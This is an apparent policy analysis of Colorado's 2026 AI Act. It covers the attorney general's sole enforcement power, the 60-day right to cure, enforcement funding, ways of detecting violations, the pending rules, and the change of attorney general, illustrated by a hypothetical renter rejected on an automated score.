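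The people who appealed probably had stronger cases than those who didn't, so the insurers would have reversed less than 80% of denials if everyone had appealed. Patients also had advantages that Colorado job applicants will lack, including doctors who could argue for them and legal deadlines for a decision. Someone turned down for one of several jobs has less reason to appeal than someone who needs surgery. The appeal rate will probably be lower in Colorado, which would ease employers' fears about the workload but leave more mistakes uncorrected.

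The attorney general could make reviews more reliable by requiring reviewers to record their own judgment of the file before they see the score. Neither the March draft nor the 2026 Act requires this. The experiments suggest that the order matters, because participants chose evenly when they had no recommendation to follow. The rule would be a small burden on landlords. It would give Ana a better chance if the reviewer agreed to look at her case, but it wouldn't help renters who never ask for a review.

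## Whether the attorney general can enforce the rules

If a tenant asks for a human review and her landlord ignores her, she cannot sue the landlord for that. She can complain to the attorney general, who alone can enforce the 2026 Act and who decides whether to pursue the case. The legislature gave his office money to write rules but none to enforce them.

### What the state and individuals can sue for

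Any violation of the 2026 Act is a deceptive trade practice under the Colorado Consumer Protection Act, the state's general law against misleading business conduct. District attorneys and injured consumers can ordinarily bring cases under that law, but legislators let only the attorney general enforce the new duties. They also wrote twice that the 2026 Act creates no new private right of action. According to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado Rewrites Its Landmark AI Law* (2026), this closes ambiguities that some people claimed to see in the 2024 Act, which also left enforcement to the attorney general.

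People keep whatever rights they already had under state and federal law. Ana could still sue:

- for race discrimination in housing
- over the other woman's eviction case, if the federal Fair Credit Reporting Act covers the vendor's report
- for deception, if the landlord had falsely advertised that it never used automated scores and this harmed her

Each of these claims requires more than a missing notice or a refused review. If the landlord breaks only the new rules, Ana has no legal claim of her own.

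The attorney general can ask a court for civil penalties and for an injunction, which orders a business to change its conduct. The maximum penalty is $20,000 per violation, according to *SB 26-189 Fiscal Note* (Armstrong and Vivek, 2026), the legislature's nonpartisan estimate of what the bill would cost the state. Suppose Ana's landlord rejects 50 renters in a year because of their scores and sends none of them the required notice. If a court counted each missing notice as a violation, the landlord could owe up to $1 million. A landlord would take a penalty that large seriously, but the money would go to the state rather than to the renters.

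### The right to cure

Burrows told The Gazette that the working group's sticking points included whether businesses should get a chance to fix a violation before they face penalties. Clark Hill's *CO Working Group Agree on Fix for Controversial CO AI Act* says the March draft protected businesses from civil penalties if they fixed a violation within 90 days, and that this protection had no end date. Shook, Hardy & Bacon wrote that it covered only penalties, so the attorney general could presumably still have sought an injunction.

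Colorado Newsline considered the cut to 60 days and the 2030 expiry the most significant change to the draft. KUNC's *Colorado's AI compromise would drop requirement* (2026) quotes Rodriguez as saying that the protection for businesses was "not an eternal get-out-of-jail-free card".

Under the 2026 Act, the attorney general first decides whether a business can cure its violation. If it can, he must send it a notice, and he may sue if it has not done so within 60 days. He can skip this step if he can show that the business violated the Act knowingly or repeatedly.

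The Act does not define a cure, which gives the attorney general a lot of discretion. Ana's landlord could send its 50 late notices within 60 days and say it had fixed everything. The attorney general could reply that the landlord had missed a 30-day deadline, that other people had since rented the apartments, and that late notices could not undo this. On that view, he could sue without warning. A more lenient attorney general might accept a promise to send notices in future.

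The exception for knowing or repeated violations is just as open to argument. The landlord's 50 missing notices could count as 50 violations or as one software mistake. It is also unclear whether a business "knowingly" breaks the Act when it knows that it sent no notices or only when it also knows that the law required them. Crenshaw asked for a rule limiting both words to systemic or uncorrected violations. That would protect a business that made one clerical error, but "repeatedly" could then mean something close to "after a warning", which would make the exception much less useful.

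The effect of a successful cure is also unclear. In early May, Armstrong and Vivek described a bill under which the attorney general could not seek penalties for a cured violation but could still seek an injunction. The signed Act does not contain that rule. It allows a lawsuit if the business fails to cure, which implies that the attorney general cannot sue at all after a cure. If courts read it that way, the Act is more favorable to businesses on this point than the March draft was.

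The best argument for a right to cure is that the duties are new and some are vague. A small landlord may not know whether a score "materially influences" its decisions. A warning letter also costs the state much less than a lawsuit and gets notices to renters sooner. Bryan Leach, who runs the Denver shopping app Ibotta, called the bill "a marked improvement" on the 2024 Act but hoped legislators would reconsider the 2030 expiry.

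The argument against giving businesses notice and time to fix violations is that a business can save money by doing nothing until the notice arrives. The exception for knowing violations should deter businesses from doing this deliberately, but the attorney general has to prove what the business knew, so a company that never asked a lawyer about the Act may be in a better position than one that asked and ignored the advice.

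Rodriguez's time limit is a reasonable compromise between these arguments, because confusion about a new law should fade. It works less well for Burrows's example, since a start-up founded in 2031 will be as new to the rules as today's companies are. Legislators could have met Burrows's objection by giving each business a cure period in its first few years. Even after the limit expires, though, the attorney general could still choose to warn a business first, but would no longer have to.

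### Money for rules but not for enforcement

On May 4, Armstrong and Vivek estimated that writing the rules would take 0.8 of an assistant attorney general's post for a year and require an appropriation of $100,403. Two days later, in a revised note, they halved the staffing estimate to 0.4 of a post and reduced the appropriation to $46,190, the amount in the final Act. Both versions describe the expected rule-making as "extensive", and neither explains the reduction.

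A full-time post is about 2,080 working hours a year, so 0.4 of a post is roughly 830 hours. In that time, a lawyer would have to consult interest groups, draft the rules, read the comments, revise the draft and prepare for a hearing. The Department of Law can also use its existing staff, and must have done so if the work took longer.

The extra money covers only the 2026–27 budget year, and the analysts put the department's additional cost at zero from July 2027. They expected complaints under the Act to add only minimally to its workload. They assumed that the department would rank these complaints alongside its other complaints about deceptive practices and investigate as its resources allowed. It would therefore have to weigh a complaint from a renter who never got a notice about a score against one from, say, a retired couple who had lost their savings to a fraudulent contractor.

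The analysts expected few new court cases because they assumed that developers and deployers "will abide by the law". That assumption looks optimistic given New York City's experience with hiring software. The computer scientist Jed Brown, by contrast, expected more complaints than the attorney general's office could handle. Both forecasts could be wrong if there are many violations but few complaints, as seems to have happened in New York.

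The budget is low, but no lower than under the 2024 Act, whose fiscal note included no money for any state agency. However, the 2024 Act required assessments and reports that would have given the attorney general a company's own documents to start from, while under the 2026 Act his staff have to find the problem first.

### How violations would come to light

Some violations are obvious to the person affected. If a landlord tells Ana about her score and then refuses to let her correct a record, she knows what happened and can complain. Complaints should work fairly well in cases like hers if someone at the Department of Law has time to read them.

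A missing notice is harder to discover. If a landlord rejects a renter without mentioning the software, the renter has no reason to think she was owed a notice. A landlord that sends no notices may therefore draw fewer complaints than one that sends them but handles the follow-up badly. If the attorney general relied only on complaints, he could end up investigating mostly businesses that were trying to comply.

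Usually, only a developer's customers will see its failures. A landlord that gets poor documentation from its vendor could report the vendor, but has little incentive to. The Act requires a deployer to give rejected people details such as the system's name and data sources, but only those the developer has supplied, so a landlord with an unhelpful vendor has less to disclose. The October draft of the rules would change this incentive for data sources, because it presumes that a deployer knows where its vendor got the data. Crenshaw wants the department to remove that presumption.

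The attorney general could look for violations without waiting for complaints. Many deployers will post their first notice on a website, so an investigator could check a few hundred employers' or landlords' sites in a week or two. The main weakness of this method, as in New York, is that a company without a notice may not use a covered system.

Developers' records could help the attorney general find deployers that fail to notify consumers. Developers must keep the update notices they send to deployers, so an investigator who obtained those notices from a tenant-screening vendor would have something close to a list of its Colorado customers. The investigator could then check which of them had told renters about the scores. One request to a large vendor could reveal hundreds of missing notices to renters. This is probably the most efficient way for a small staff to enforce the Act, though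 the Act doesn't require the attorney general to use it.

Deployers' records could also help the attorney general enforce the rules. Fisher Phillips notes that the August draft of the rules went beyond the statute in specifying which records employers need to prove that they complied. Such rules make investigations quicker, since a business that can't produce a record of a human review will have trouble showing that it did one.

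None of these methods would reveal whether a system discriminates. In August, the Colorado Department of Law asked the public whether developers should have to disclose how they tested a system and what they found, or state that they did not test it. Such a rule would reduce the advantage the 2026 Act gives developers that never look for bias. It would not force them to test, but a developer might not want to tell every customer in writing that it hadn't. Business groups could object that the Act mentions only "known" limitations and risks. The department could answer that customers need to know about the tests to judge how far to trust the developer's list of known risks.

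Starting in January 2028, the attorney general must report to legislators each year how many cases his office has filed and completed, how many cure periods it has offered, how many of those businesses missed, and how often a cure was impossible. But this duty is in the same subsection as the right to cure, and the whole subsection expires on January 1, 2030, so he will have to report only twice. After that, legislators will have no required figures to help them judge whether ending the right to cure made businesses more careful.

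### The unfinished rules

The 2026 Act requires the attorney general to adopt rules by January 1, 2027. Attorney General Weiser took informal comments until July 13 and filed a first draft on August 11. His office promised a revised version by September 23 but issued it on October 6. It held its formal hearing on October 26 and stopped taking written comments that night. Weiser had apparently not adopted final rules by early December.

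In September, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce requested a grace period, and at the October hearing technology and banking groups complained about the tight schedule, according to Law360. In his comments for the Chamber that day, Crenshaw asked that no duty under the rules begin until at least twelve months after the final version appears. Failing that, he wanted the department to phase the duties in. He also asked for an estimate of businesses' compliance costs, which the department had not published.

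Under the draft, a deployer that did not hold a person's data itself would have 15 days to give the person a list of every third party that did, with instructions for contacting each one. Crenshaw argued that companies with many vendors could not trace data that quickly, and suggested 45 days. Such a list would lead Ana to the company that had confused her with another woman in its records.

Weiser's office kept the January 1 date. In a cover letter to the October draft, it said the attorney general would focus on "egregious and intentional violations" and use "appropriate discretion" while businesses came into compliance. Crenshaw correctly objected that this promise is not binding and that the office had not defined the phrase or given examples. If the office could not legally delay the rules, he wanted it to say so and to write the promise into the rules.

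A twelve-month delay would have helped businesses less than it seems, because the statute applies to decisions made on or after January 1, 2027, and the attorney general cannot change that date. If he postponed only the rules, businesses would still have to provide notices and reviews, but with less guidance on what these should contain. The signed text does not require the attorney general to finish the rules by January 1, 2027 for the Act to take effect, although Davis Polk's *Colorado repeals and replaces landmark AI Act* (2026) suggests that it does.

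The Act appears to contain a numbering mistake. Legislators brought a few provisions into force as soon as Polis signed it, so that the attorney general could begin writing rules. The first two require him to make rules on notices and consumer rights. The third is the subsection on adding parties to a lawsuit, apparently listed in place of the one before it, which lets him clarify "materially influence". As written, the Act delays that power until January 1, 2027, and a business could use this to challenge a December rule on the phrase's meaning. The challenge would probably fail, because the Department of Law also relies on its general power to make rules under the Consumer Protection Act and on the 2024 Act, which remains on the statute book until the end of the year.

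The April order in xAI's case in effect gives businesses a grace period that lasts until 14 days after the court rules on an injunction. A landlord that sends no notices in January 2027 will break the law, but the attorney general may never be able to penalize it for those violations. Nobody knows when the court will rule, so a business that relies on the grace period could lose it with two weeks' warning.

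### A new attorney general

Weiser will leave the attorney general's office soon after the Act takes effect. He won the election for governor on November 3 and will replace Polis early in 2027 (Paul, 2026, *Democrat Phil Weiser easily beats Republican Victor Marx*). Jena Griswold, Colorado's Democratic secretary of state, won the race to succeed him as attorney general and takes over in January.

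The change of attorney general strengthens Crenshaw's objection to the promise about egregious and intentional violations. Weiser's office made that promise, but Griswold will decide almost every case and can set different priorities. KOAA's *Democrat Jena Griswold projected to become Colorado’s next Attorney General* (2026) reports that her campaign focused on rights, public safety and federal policy, so businesses have little idea how she will treat a landlord that forgets to send required notices. The court's order will probably bind her too, because a lawsuit against a state official over official duties normally continues against the successor.

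Griswold could also amend the rules after the usual notice and hearing. As governor, Weiser will propose budgets, so he will have a say in whether his successor gets any staff to enforce the rules he wrote. He will also decide whether to sign any changes to the Act, including the right to sue that Representative Mabrey plans to propose in 2027.
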